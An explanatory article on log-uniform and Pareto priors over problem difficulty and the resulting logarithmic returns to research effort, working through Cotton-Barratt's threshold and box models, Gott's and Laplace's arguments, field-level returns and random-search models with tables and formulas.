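# Log-uniform difficulty priors and logarithmic returns to research effort

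## Difficulty as an unknown amount of effort

A log-uniform difficulty prior describes how hard an unsolved problem might be when nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it will take. A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before seeing new evidence. The log-uniform prior gives every tenfold range of effort the same probability, so a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 years of one researcher's work as between 100 and 1,000. Under this prior, each doubling of the total effort should add about the same chance of success. This pattern is called logarithmic returns because the expected gain grows with the logarithm of the effort.

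The idea comes from attempts to decide which research to fund. A benefit-cost analysis compares a project's benefits with its cost, but for much research nobody knows the cost. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave the example of nuclear fusion in a March 2014 discussion summarised in Grace (2014), *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*. He said people have some idea how valuable fusion power would be but not much idea how hard it is to achieve. Governments fund fusion anyway, and he wanted to make explicit the guess about the odds of success that their choice of funding level implies.

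### The threshold model

Effort is the total resources people have put into a problem so far, measured in money or researcher-years. Cotton-Barratt set out the approach in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), where he gives every problem a critical threshold, D, which he calls its difficulty. The problem is solved completely once total effort reaches D, and not at all before then.

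Suppose a proof has difficulty D of exactly 400 researcher-years. A graph of success against effort then stays at zero up to 400 and jumps to one. Nobody knows D beforehand, so a funder has to average over its possible values. If ten possible thresholds each have a probability of one tenth, the averaged graph rises in ten small steps. If the probability is spread over every point in between, the steps merge into a smooth curve. The height of the curve at any level of effort is the probability that the problem will have been solved by then. The smoothness comes entirely from the funder's uncertainty, since the problem itself has a single threshold.

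The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, is a clear example from mathematics. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859, and no one proved or disproved it for more than a century and a half. Mathematicians expected it to remain open for decades more, according to the Czech news channel ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu*. Then in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, specialists in machine-checked proof have expressed confidence in it, but no readable version exists yet, and the institute that offers a prize for the problem requires at least two years of scrutiny. If the proof stands, the graph for this problem is a step that came earlier than mathematicians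 expected.

Such a graph does not show partial results. The Goldbach conjecture of 1742 holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a proof by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra of a weaker statement, in which the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors. The weaker statement had been open since at least 2018. Number theorists may well find the method useful, but under the threshold model progress on the original conjecture is still zero.

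Cotton-Barratt granted that a fixed threshold is a simplification, since resources are not all alike and researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he expected that allowing for this would change the estimates little. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, includes luck in an economic model. A person thinks up approaches without knowing which are good and divides a fixed budget of effort among them. Effort on a good approach brings success at a rate that depends on the unknown difficulty. A long run of failure can therefore mean that the problem is hard or that the approaches are poor, whereas in the threshold model it means only that D exceeds the effort so far.

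### One-off and repeatable problems

The difficulty of many expensive projects can be estimated directly. Cotton-Barratt opens his essay by asking how hard it is to build an economical fusion reactor, to prove or disprove the Goldbach conjecture, to produce a machine superintelligence, and to write down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts these with giving a laptop to every child, which is also hard, but a planner can estimate the cost fairly well from the price of a laptop, the number of children and the cost of delivery.

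Effort is easier to estimate when a task is repetitive. Engineering problems often consist of performing a known task many times, so the effort needed for the first few rounds is a guide to the rest. Some knowledge work is similar. No two pages are the same, but a proofreader has seen many similar ones and can estimate the time for one page moderately well. The estimate for a 100,000-word book is better still, because the slow and quick pages average out. Another of Cotton-Barratt's examples is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, where more money buys more of something whose cost-effectiveness people already know, at least approximately.

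A one-off problem needs solving only once, so there are no earlier cases to learn from. Finding the solution may take enormous effort, but copying it takes almost none. Research questions are the main example, and Cotton-Barratt thinks that some political lobbying for a single change to a system may be another.

Breaking a research problem into parts seldom helps much in estimating the total effort, because one part can require nearly all of it. If a problem has ten sub-questions and the first nine took a month each, the tenth could still take much longer than the other nine together.

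The difficulty of real projects is often partly known. Cotton-Barratt imagines a task with a part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of effort, so the total must be at least 1,000. He also imagines a goal that a slow, routine method would certainly reach with 100,000 units, though a quicker method might exist. A sensible person would then concentrate probability around 100,000. In both cases we know something definite about the scale of the work, so the claim of complete ignorance no longer holds.

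### Putting numbers on ignorance

Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that we don't know the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, D, if we put at most a 30 per cent probability on D lying between X and 10X, whatever amount of effort we choose for X. The 30 per cent threshold is adjustable, and a lower one requires more uncertainty.

People who are this unsure think in multiples, so a logarithmic axis suits them. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. On a linear axis from 0 to 100,000, everything below 1,000 would fall in the first hundredth of the line.

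The table shows one possible set of beliefs about a problem, with invented figures that pass the 30 per cent test.

| Difficulty (researcher-years) | Prior probability | Cumulative probability | Probability after 100 researcher-years of failure | Prior gain per researcher-year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1.1 |
| 10 to 100 | 20% | 30% | 0% | 0.22 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 30% | 60% | 43% | 0.033 |
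| 1,000 to 10,000 | 25% | 85% | 36% | 0.0028 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 15% | 100% | 21% | 0.00017 |

The second column is the prior. Summing it from the top down to a given row gives the cumulative probability, the chance that the difficulty is no greater than the upper end of that row. An effort of 1,000 researcher-years has a 60 per cent chance of success. The smooth curve of the threshold model is this cumulative probability plotted against effort.

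Now suppose that researchers have spent 100 researcher-years on the problem without solving it. This effort to date, z, rules out the first two rows, leaving 70 per cent of the probability. Dividing each remaining row by 0.7 brings the total back to 100 per cent, so the third row rises from 30 per cent to about 43 per cent. These revised probabilities are the posterior, which is the prior updated on the evidence.

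Failure has made the problem seem harder. If each row's probability is spread evenly along the logarithmic axis, the median difficulty rises from about 460 researcher-years to about 1,600. But the probability that the problem takes between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years has also risen, from 30 to 43 per cent, because the easier possibilities have been ruled out.

Researchers usually learn more from their work than that it has not succeeded. Cotton-Barratt remarks that nobody needs a good estimate of fusion's difficulty to see that another $100 will not solve it today. A problem may also be impossible at any level of effort, like building a perpetual motion machine. Someone who gives this possibility some probability will have a cumulative probability curve that levels off below 100 per cent.

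### Diminishing returns, average and marginal

The last column of the table falls with each row. Returns diminish when each further unit of effort adds less than the one before it, and in this example that happens even where the probability in a row goes up. The third row has more probability than the second, but it is spread over 900 researcher-years instead of 90.

When returns diminish, the marginal gain (what the next unit of effort adds) is smaller than the average gain (the total gain so far divided by total effort). Judged before any work begins, the first 1,000 researcher-years add 60 percentage points to the probability of success, an average of 0.06 points each. The next 9,000 add 25 points, or less than 0.003 each. If the first 1,000 fail, rescaling for that failure raises the second figure to about 0.007, still only around a ninth of the average for the first 1,000. A funder deciding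 whether to pay for more work needs the marginal figure. A field's past record is an average, so it will usually overstate what the next grant will achieve.

Even the marginal gain does not determine what a grant achieves, because someone else might have done the work later. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt observes that the average value of research would be the right measure if research skipped now could never be done later, but usually it can be. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) therefore counts the benefit of extra effort mainly as an earlier solution. For example, a malaria vaccine that arrives a year sooner gives the world one more year with a vaccine. He makes an exception for cases such as a cypher that matters for a single message. Work with a deadline is a wider exception. If a solution is useless after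 a certain date, extra effort is valuable to the extent that it raises the probability that Z, the effort by the deadline, will reach D.

### Where the models came from

Cotton-Barratt wrote the essays in 2014 and 2015 at two connected organisations in Oxford, the university's Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project. The project was new and aimed to advise policymakers and philanthropists on where resources would do the most good. By Grace's account, it had about one and a half full-time workers in March 2014. Its work on unprecedented technological risks led to his interest in projects of unknown cost. He presented the models at a conference in Oxford in July 2014, published the essay on cost-effectiveness that December, and drew the series together in *Project overview* in February 2015.

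In his guide to the series, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt calls the models crude but easy to work with, and hopes they will make it easier for people to attempt Fermi estimates, which are quick calculations from rough inputs. Max Dalton used the methods to make rough estimates for research into neglected diseases, and another piece, written with the charity Giving What We Can, estimated the value of medical research as a whole. GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, two organisations that advise people on doing good, already compared causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, which is how readily a problem yields to more work. Cotton-Barratt arrived at a formula with much the same three parts without intending to.

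Before Cotton-Barratt, Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed a power-law distribution for the effort needed to build a general-purpose artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that scientific fields show logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt came across Rescher's work only after his own model had led him to the same prediction.

Since then, people have taken four main views on what to believe about difficulty. One group holds that someone with no idea of a problem's scale should consider each doubling of effort equally likely to bring success. A second argues that progress across a whole field is roughly logarithmic because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. A third thinks that people generally know enough to name a most likely order of magnitude, and prefers a log-normal distribution, a bell curve over the logarithm of difficulty,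 which makes the chance of success follow an S-shaped curve. Critics of the log-uniform prior object that its logarithmic scale and its smallest and largest difficulties are arbitrary choices that affect the answers.

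## The case from ignorance: every doubling of effort is equally promising

Cotton-Barratt has two arguments for expecting logarithmic returns. One assumes that a person knows nothing about how hard a problem is. The other assumes only that the person cannot name the right order of magnitude, and it leads to the box model, a log-uniform prior with a smallest and a largest plausible difficulty. In both, the chance that one more unit of effort brings success falls as more effort is spent, but the two can give very different values for that chance.

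### From ignorance to a power law

Suppose one person measures effort in researcher-years and another in researcher-months. If neither has any idea of a problem's scale, their priors over its difficulty should have the same shape. A prior with this property is scale-free, and only power laws have it. In a power law, the probability density at difficulty D (the probability per unit of effort) is proportional to 1/D^(1+α), where the shape parameter α is constant.

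The shape parameter α controls how quickly probability falls as difficulty rises. Each tenfold range has 10^−α times the probability of the range just below it. If α is 1, a difficulty between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years is a tenth as likely as one between 10 and 100. If α is 0, the two ranges are equally likely, which is the log-uniform prior.

Cotton-Barratt argues only that the prior must be a power law. He finds it hard to see how anyone could work out α from first principles, and hopes to estimate it from a very broad class of solved problems. Under a stricter idea of ignorance, the range from 10 to 100 must have the same probability in every unit, so α has to be 0. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, traces this prior to the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who applied it to how long things last. Ord describes it as the maximum entropy prior for a positive quantity, roughly the one that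 adds the least information, though critics doubt that any prior can represent pure ignorance.

A power law does not give usable probabilities by itself, because the total over all difficulties from zero to infinity is infinite. The effort to date fixes this if α is above 0. Failure up to z rules out every lower difficulty, and rescaling what remains gives a Pareto distribution:

Chance that the problem is still unsolved at effort Z = (z/Z)^α

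At Z = 2z this is 2^−α, so the chance that doubling the effort solves the problem is 1 − 2^−α, which is 50 per cent if α is 1 and 13 per cent if α is 0.2. Because z cancels out, this chance is the same after ten researcher-years of failure as after ten thousand. The marginal chance, from one extra unit of effort, is α/z. If α is 0.2 and 1,000 researcher-years have already been spent, the next researcher-year has a 1 in 5,000 chance of solving the problem.

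If α is 0, infinitely many tenfold ranges remain above z even after the low difficulties are removed. All are equally likely, so no finite amount of effort has any chance of success. Gott avoids this by asking how likely an observer would be to look at this particular moment. Something that lasts 1,000 years has ten times as many moments as something that lasts 100, so any one moment is a tenth as likely to be the one the observer sees. Allowing for this raises α from 0 to 1.

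Applied to research, Gott's step treats the effort spent so far as a random point between the start of work and the solution. This assumption seems doubtful if funders ask about a problem because it looks nearly solved. Ord also warns that the result depends on having no information at all, and that the distribution generally stops being a power law once someone learns more.

### A constant but unknown chance

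Cotton-Barratt credits the Pareto proposal to Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013). They modelled time instead of effort, and an event earlier than the arrival of artificial general intelligence. According to *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, they wanted to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress they needed. They compared this to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway.

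Fallenstein and Mennen justified the distribution in three ways. The first was dimensional analysis, which is close to the argument from units above. The second was a connection with stable distributions, for which the sum of independent draws has a distribution of the same shape as a single draw. The third was the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace set out in 1814, and it is the easiest of the three to apply to research.

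Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown proportion of black balls, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. If every proportion was equally likely at the start and the first n balls were all white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n+2). If each draw is a researcher-year and a black ball means the problem is solved, then after 100 failures the next researcher-year has a 1/102 chance of success, or about 1 per cent. The chance of at least one success in the next 100 researcher-years is just under 50 per cent.

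Ord shows that the same thing happens when effort is continuous. Suppose each unit of effort has the same chance of success, and any value of that chance between zero and some maximum is equally likely. After enough failure, beliefs about the remaining effort approach a Pareto distribution with α equal to 1, because continued failure is evidence that the chance was low all along.

This derivation does not need a fixed threshold. Any researcher-year might bring the lucky idea, and the marginal chance of success still falls as 1/z. The derivation therefore supports Cotton-Barratt's expectation that allowing for luck would not change his estimates much, at least in their general pattern.

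Ord also lets the underlying chance rise or fall as a power of the time so far, with exponent β, and finds that α = β + 1. With effort in place of time, a field whose chance of success per researcher-year doubles whenever total effort doubles has β = 1 and α = 2, so its doubling chance is 75 per cent. If researchers are running out of ideas and β is −0.5, α is 0.5 and the doubling chance is 29 per cent. Someone who doesn't know a problem's scale may well not know β either.

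The result also fails if people are sure that the chance of success per unit of effort is above some minimum. After enough failure, they would conclude that the chance was close to that minimum, and each further unit of effort would then be about as likely to succeed as the last.

### Evidence for the Pareto distribution

Readers of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, the Global Priorities Project's forum copy of Cotton-Barratt's essay, questioned the choice of distribution in the comments. One asked why problem difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems had followed one. Cotton-Barratt replied that Fallenstein and Mennen gave fuller justifications, and that he wasn't really defending the Pareto distribution.

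Gott tested a related method on Broadway plays and world leaders. He predicted with 95 per cent confidence that the total run of each play then showing would be between 40/39 and 40 times its run so far. Of the 44 plays, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the predicted range. He made the same prediction for 313 world leaders and was right about 94 per cent of them.

These results are weaker support than they look. Ord shows that such estimates are well calibrated whatever the true distribution, if people make them at random moments in a lifespan. This holds even for human lives, where the expected remaining time shrinks with age after infancy. Good calibration therefore does not show that lifespans follow a Pareto distribution. The results also concern plays and politicians rather than research problems.

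Mathematical conjectures are closer to the subject. A footnote to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 forum post that builds on Cotton-Barratt's work, reports that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while the number of mathematicians grows roughly exponentially. If the percentage refers to conjectures still open, a Pareto distribution predicts this. The footnote gives no rates, but suppose mathematicians prove 1 per cent of the open conjectures a year and total effort grows by 3 per cent a year. Then α is about one third, and each doubling of effort solves about a fifth of the remaining conjectures. However, a list of famous conjectures leaves out the questions that people answered quickly.

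Cotton-Barratt had reservations about the Pareto distribution. It always gives a real chance of solving the problem in the next minute, but people may be confident that the solution is not that close. It also implies that the problem is certainly solvable, which is not true of every problem. People who know such things about a problem are not completely ignorant, so he looked for an argument that would still apply to them.

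### From a broad curve to a box

Cotton-Barratt's second argument starts from the 30 per cent condition, which holds when no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30 per cent probability. He accepts that people's real beliefs are too complicated to write down, and asks what they are likely to have in common. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, they should form a fairly smooth curve, because uncertainty blurs the details. The curve will probably have a single peak, unless people have several distinct ideas of how the solution might come, and it has to be wide to meet the 30 per cent condition.

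A wide, smooth curve is nearly flat over any short stretch, so he treats it as flat there. A distribution that is flat on a logarithmic axis is log-uniform. Benford's law reflects the same pattern. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, about 30 per cent begin with 1, because the distance from 1 to 2 is about 30 per cent of the distance from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic axis.

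The 30 per cent condition does not guarantee flatness by itself. Someone could assign 25 per cent each to difficulties of exactly 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. These beliefs meet the condition, but most doublings of effort would have no chance of success and a few would have 25 per cent. The smoothness assumption is therefore essential. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes it more precise by requiring that the probability of success change by no more than a factor of about 1.5 from one doubling to the next in the main part of the curve.

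The curve can't be flat everywhere, because its total probability would then be infinite. Cotton-Barratt therefore estimates a lower limit x and an upper limit y for the difficulty. He assumes a flat distribution between them and no probability outside, which makes the graph a box. The box meets the 30 per cent condition only if it covers at least three and a third orders of magnitude, so y must be at least about 2,150 times x.

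In his example, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The same is true for the invented beliefs in the first section's table. A box over the same five tenfold ranges gives each 20 per cent, which is twice the table's probability for the easiest range and within a factor of 1.5 of its probabilities for the others.

### The formulas

The box runs from ln x to ln y on the logarithmic axis, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its width is ln y − ln x, which equals ln(y/x). Its area must be 1, so its height is 1/ln(y/x). The chance of success by effort Z is the share of the box to the left of Z:

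Chance of success by effort Z = ln(Z/x) / ln(y/x)

If x = 100 and y = 1,000,000 researcher-years, the log-uniform prior covers four tenfold ranges with 25 per cent in each, so an effort of 10,000 has a 50 per cent chance of success. Each doubling of effort within the prior's range adds ln 2/ln(y/x), or 7.5 percentage points here, to the chance of success. Returns are therefore logarithmic, and the marginal chance of success at effort Z is 1/(Z ln(y/x)) per researcher-year.

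All of this describes beliefs before work begins. If researchers have reached effort z without success, the part of the box to the left of z disappears. What remains has an area of ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). The part between z and a later effort Z has an area of ln(Z/z)/ln(y/x). Dividing the second area by the first gives the chance of success by Z after failure up to z:

Chance of success by effort Z, after failure up to z = ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z)

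After effort z has failed, the smallest plausible difficulty no longer matters, and the marginal chance of success is 1/(z ln(y/z)), where y is the largest plausible difficulty. In the example, failure up to 10,000 researcher-years leaves two equally likely tenfold ranges, so the chance of success by 100,000 is 50 per cent. The next researcher-year has a chance of about 1 in 46,000 of bringing the solution, twice what it was before any work began.

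Specifying the box requires only its two limits, not the mean difficulty. The Pareto distribution requires α, and a mean would not help there because it is infinite if α is 1 or less. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to estimate the width of the box than to choose α.

The upper limit can be an effort at which success is still uncertain. In his later essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt gives the marginal chance as p/(z ln(y/z)), where p is the chance, given the failure so far, of a solution with effort y or less. A person can choose any convenient y and estimate p, or choose p and estimate y.

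*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* demonstrates this with anti-ageing medicine. The post recommends middling values of p, between about 0.2 and 0.8, and uses 0.2 for this estimate. The person making the estimate thought that a 20 per cent chance of success would take more than 10 times the effort to date but less than 10,000 times, and settled on 300. With that multiple as y/z, the chance that doubling the effort to date brings success is p ln 2/ln(y/z), or 2.4 per cent. A multiple of 10 would give 6 per cent and a multiple of 10,000 would give 1.5 per cent, so a thousandfold difference in the multiple changes the answer by a factor of four.

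### What uncertainty does to an extra contribution

The width of the box also affects how much one contributor can expect to achieve. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a later forum post, uses the box model to show how a single best guess can mislead. Suppose researchers have worked on a problem for 10,000 researcher-years without solving it, others will bring the total to 50,000, and a new group could add 5,000 more. If the group relies only on its best guess that the problem will take 52,000, its work looks certain to make the difference between failure and success.

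With an upper limit of 1,000,000, the chance that the difficulty lies between 50,000 and 55,000 is ln(1.1)/ln(100), or about 2 per cent. If the upper limit is 100 million, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Greater uncertainty lowers the chance because it spreads the same total probability over more orders of magnitude. According to the post, a small chance may still justify the work if the problem is important enough.

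### Comparing the box and the Pareto distribution

The marginal chance is 1/(z ln(y/z)) in the box model and α/z under the Pareto distribution. The two are equal when α is 1/ln(y/z), which is the value of α in the table's comparison of doubling chances.

| Upper limit divided by effort to date (y/z) | Box: doubling chance now | Matching α | Pareto: doubling chance now | Box: doubling chance after ten times as much failed effort |
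|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 0.22 | 14% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.14 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 0.11 | 7.2% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.07 | 4.9% | 6% |

The two models give similar probabilities of success for the next doubling, but they diverge after further failure. The Pareto probability stays the same because the distribution has no upper limit, while the box probability rises because failure narrows the range in which the solution must lie. When z reaches half of y, the box model implies that the next doubling is certain to succeed, which is credible only if the upper limit is real.

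The box differs much more from the versions of the Pareto distribution with α equal to 1. Gott's argument and Laplace's rule both give a 50 per cent chance of success in the next doubling of effort. To match their marginal chance, the box would need an upper limit only 2.7 times the effort to date, which is far too narrow for someone who claims not to know the order of magnitude of the effort required. Two people who both claim ignorance can still disagree by a factor of three to ten about the chance of success in the next doubling. The box seems more reasonable for a problem that might be extremely hard, because it gives weight to the high orders of magnitude directly.

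Intuition is a rough check on these figures. In the comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, one person imagined a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem of unknown difficulty without solving it. The commenter thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably more than 1 per cent, and that the student would need strong evidence that the problem was hard to put the chance below 3 per cent. Another commenter thought less than 1 per cent was reasonable if the student could get no hints and learn no new material. That student knows not only that they have failed so far, but also that they have no new tools to try.

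### Problems that may be impossible

Both models assume that a solution exists. One forum reader illustrated this by asking how long Cotton-Barratt expected to practise before a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that he should have stated the assumption, and said that the model gives the chances of success if the problem is solvable. Another reader found it hard to see how failure should change both the estimate of the effort needed and the belief that the problem is solvable at the same time. Cotton-Barratt said that this works out fairly simply in the box model.

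For example, suppose the limits are again 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years and the prior chance that the problem is soluble is 80 per cent. The box spreads this chance evenly over four tenfold ranges, with 20 per cent in each. The remaining 20 per cent is the chance that the problem is insoluble.

| Difficulty (researcher-years) | Before work begins | After failure up to 10,000 | After failure up to 100,000 |
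|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Impossible | 20% | 33% | 50% |

If the problem is still unsolved after 10,000 researcher-years, we can rule out the first two rows, which held 40 per cent of the probability. The other three rows hold 20 per cent each, or 60 per cent in total. The problem is soluble in two of them, so the chance that it is soluble has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Only one of the three puts the solution below 100,000 researcher-years, so the chance of success by that point is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

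The formulas give the same answer. With z at 10,000 and y at 1,000,000, p is 0.67. If the problem is soluble, the chance of success by 100,000 is ln(10)/ln(100), or 0.5, and 0.67 × 0.5 is 0.33. The chance of success per doubling is 0.67 × 15 per cent, or 10 per cent.

Confidence that a solution exists falls slowly as attempts fail. One reader described an engineer who gives a bridge design a 25 per cent chance of meeting certain constraints, and who would lower this to under 10 per cent after enough failed work. In the box model, the chance falls to 10 per cent once failed effort has covered two thirds of the box's width on a log scale. If the limits were 100 and 1,000,000 units of effort, that would take about 46,000 units.

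Cotton-Barratt doubted that the updating matters much in practice. He would take his best current estimate of the probability that the problem is solvable and multiply the value of the work by that probability. That is enough for a decision today, but someone planning many years of work would need to know how the estimate will change along the way.

### Where the approximation fails

Logarithmic returns break down in Cotton-Barratt's two examples of partly known difficulty. If the box from 100 to 1,000,000 describes the unknown part of a task, and the predictable part adds 1,000 units, no total effort below 1,100 can succeed. The chance of success is 25 per cent for the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 units, 12 per cent for the next doubling and 9 per cent for the one after that. The chance for later doublings approaches the usual 7.5 per cent, so returns are roughly logarithmic only at high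 levels of effort.

The slow method that is certain to work at 100,000 units has the opposite effect. The 25 per cent probability that the box put between 100,000 and 1,000,000 moves to exactly 100,000. Each doubling up to 50,000 units still adds 7.5 percentage points, but the doubling from 50,000 to 100,000 adds 32.5.

A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* described logarithmic returns as "essentially an ignorance prior", then gave the example of a COVID-19 vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease emerged. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion had an appreciable chance of solving the problem, but going from $1 million to $2 million did not, because $2 million could not pay for distribution to billions of people. Anyone who knew the cost of distribution could rule out most of the lower doublings.

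A more common difficulty is that researchers can often tell they are nowhere near a solution. The box can allow for this if they can put a minimum on the total effort required. Suppose failure has reached 10,000 researcher-years, the upper limit is 1,000,000, and researchers are sure that they need at least 20,000. The box then starts at 20,000. The doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 has no chance of success, the next has an 18 per cent chance, and the chance of a solution by 100,000 falls from 50 to 41 per cent. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving on when artificial general intelligence might arrive, allows for a similar change. Its prior takes account of the failure to build such a system by the end of 2020, and its author notes that the analysis can also cover the belief that success will not come in the next six years.

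Cotton-Barratt thinks this issue affects decisions less than it seems to. A researcher-year of work today cannot solve the research problem today, but it leaves the total one researcher-year higher at every later date. If the solution takes a total of 60,000 researcher-years, the field will reach it slightly sooner. This holds as long as others keep contributing and a later solution is still useful.

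The correction becomes large when success is very far off. In his essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the marginal chance by a further factor, θ, to account for how far the real situation departs from the box. He says θ could be small enough for sending people to other stars to remove almost all of the value of extra work now. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* therefore restricts the simple formula to problems that people could plausibly solve in the next decade or two, even if they probably won't.

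## The case from whole fields: easy problems are solved first

The argument from ignorance is hard to check because it applies to one problem at a time. Researchers working on a single problem see failure and then perhaps a solution, and they learn little from either about whether their prior over its difficulty was right. A field with hundreds of problems leaves a record of how much effort people put in and what they solved. If returns to research are logarithmic, the pattern should be visible in that record.

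### The law of logarithmic returns

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt argues that a field with many disparate problems will tend to give logarithmic returns over a reasonable range of effort. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns, using "law" loosely, as in Moore's law, and expects it to hold only as a first approximation.

The law covers both the returns people expect before the work is done (ex ante) and the returns they observe afterward (ex post). The ex post returns to a single problem form only one step, but in a large field there are many small steps that together look like a curve.

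Cotton-Barratt assumes that the difficulties of the problems range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that the benefit of solving a problem has no significant correlation with its difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. If one were, the graph would jump when researchers reached it. In that case, he suggests going back to the model for a single problem or combining the two models.

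Suppose a field has ten problems with difficulties between 1 and 10 researcher-years, ten between 10 and 100, and ten between 100 and 1,000. If the difficulties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, the first ten take about 39 researcher-years altogether, the next ten about 390 and the last ten about 3,900. Each group takes ten times as much work as the one before and brings the same benefit on average. Researchers who solve the easy problems first therefore get ten more solutions each time total effort rises tenfold.

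The result depends heavily on how benefit relates to difficulty. If each tenfold range of difficulty held twice the benefit of the range below, each tenfold rise in effort would yield about twice as much as the last, and returns would follow a power law. If the easy problems were also the most valuable, returns would diminish faster than logarithmically. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits, but he thinks his assumptions are reasonable for many real fields.

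### The order of work

Returns also depend on which problems researchers choose. Someone who knew the benefit and difficulty of every problem would start with the one with the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If benefits vary less than difficulties, these ratios also range over several orders of magnitude, so returns are still roughly logarithmic. Someone who knew only the difficulties would start with the easiest problem. Someone who knew nothing would put equal effort into all the problems in parallel, and would also solve the easiest first. Cotton-Barratt expects real researchers to do better than someone who knew nothing and worse than someone who knew both benefits and difficulties.

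He tested parallel work in a spreadsheet with 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest has a difficulty of 1 and each problem after that is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. Solving all of them takes about 2,610 units of effort. His own total of 2,484 leaves out the last problem. Since the benefits are equal, the problem with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty is always the easiest one left, so the table has only two columns of results.

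| Total effort | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 53 | 21 |
| 500 | 66 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

When researchers take the easiest problem first, each doubling of effort solves 13 or 14 more problems, so returns are logarithmic. If they instead work on all the problems in parallel, they have solved fewer at every stage, because much of their early effort goes into hard problems that they are far from solving. But successive doublings solve 17, 20 and 23 more, because as the easy problems are solved, the effort is divided among fewer remaining ones. Returns therefore fall more slowly than the logarithmic law predicts.

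Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return after 2,000 units should be half what it was after 1,000. In the parallel case it falls only by a factor of about 1.4. In a larger field of 200 problems, still each 1.05 times as hard as the last, it falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2, because researchers have solved only about a quarter of the problems after 2,000 units.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that this distortion matters much in practice, because it arises from the list of problems getting shorter, but work in most fields raises new questions. He thinks the classification of finite simple groups might be an exception, since mathematicians set out to complete a definite list.

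The approximation is also poor at the start of a field. In the same example, researchers who take the easiest problems first solve 8 problems with 10 units of effort, 14 with 20, 22 with 40 and 32 with 80. Each doubling adds more than the one before because the first problems are all of similar difficulty, and researchers have not yet reached the range where each new problem takes much more effort than the last. The approximation is poor at the end of a field too, because the problems run out.

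### Searching for the best idea

Economists have a second explanation for logarithmic returns, which treats research as a random search and does not distinguish easy problems from hard ones. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, Evenson and Kislev (1976) assumed that each trial draws one technique at random from a fixed set, and that people use the best one found so far. Their main example was sugarcane breeding, in which a research station grows thousands of seedlings from crosses between plants and keeps the few that yield most.

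They illustrated the model with the exponential distribution, in which high yields are rarer than low ones by a constant proportion at each step up. If θ is the lowest possible yield and 1/λ is the average amount by which a trial exceeds it, the expected best yield from n trials is:

Expected best of n trials = θ + (1/λ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets is close to ln n + 0.58 for large n. It is 2.9 after 10 trials, 5.2 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000, so each tenfold increase in trials improves the best yield by about 2.3/λ.

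Two facts explain the formula. All n trials are equally likely to be the best, so the nth sets a new record with probability 1/n. In an exponential distribution, a new record beats the old one by 1/λ on average, however high the old one was. The expected gain from the nth trial is therefore 1/(λn), which is inversely proportional to the effort so far, like the marginal chance of success in the models of a single problem.

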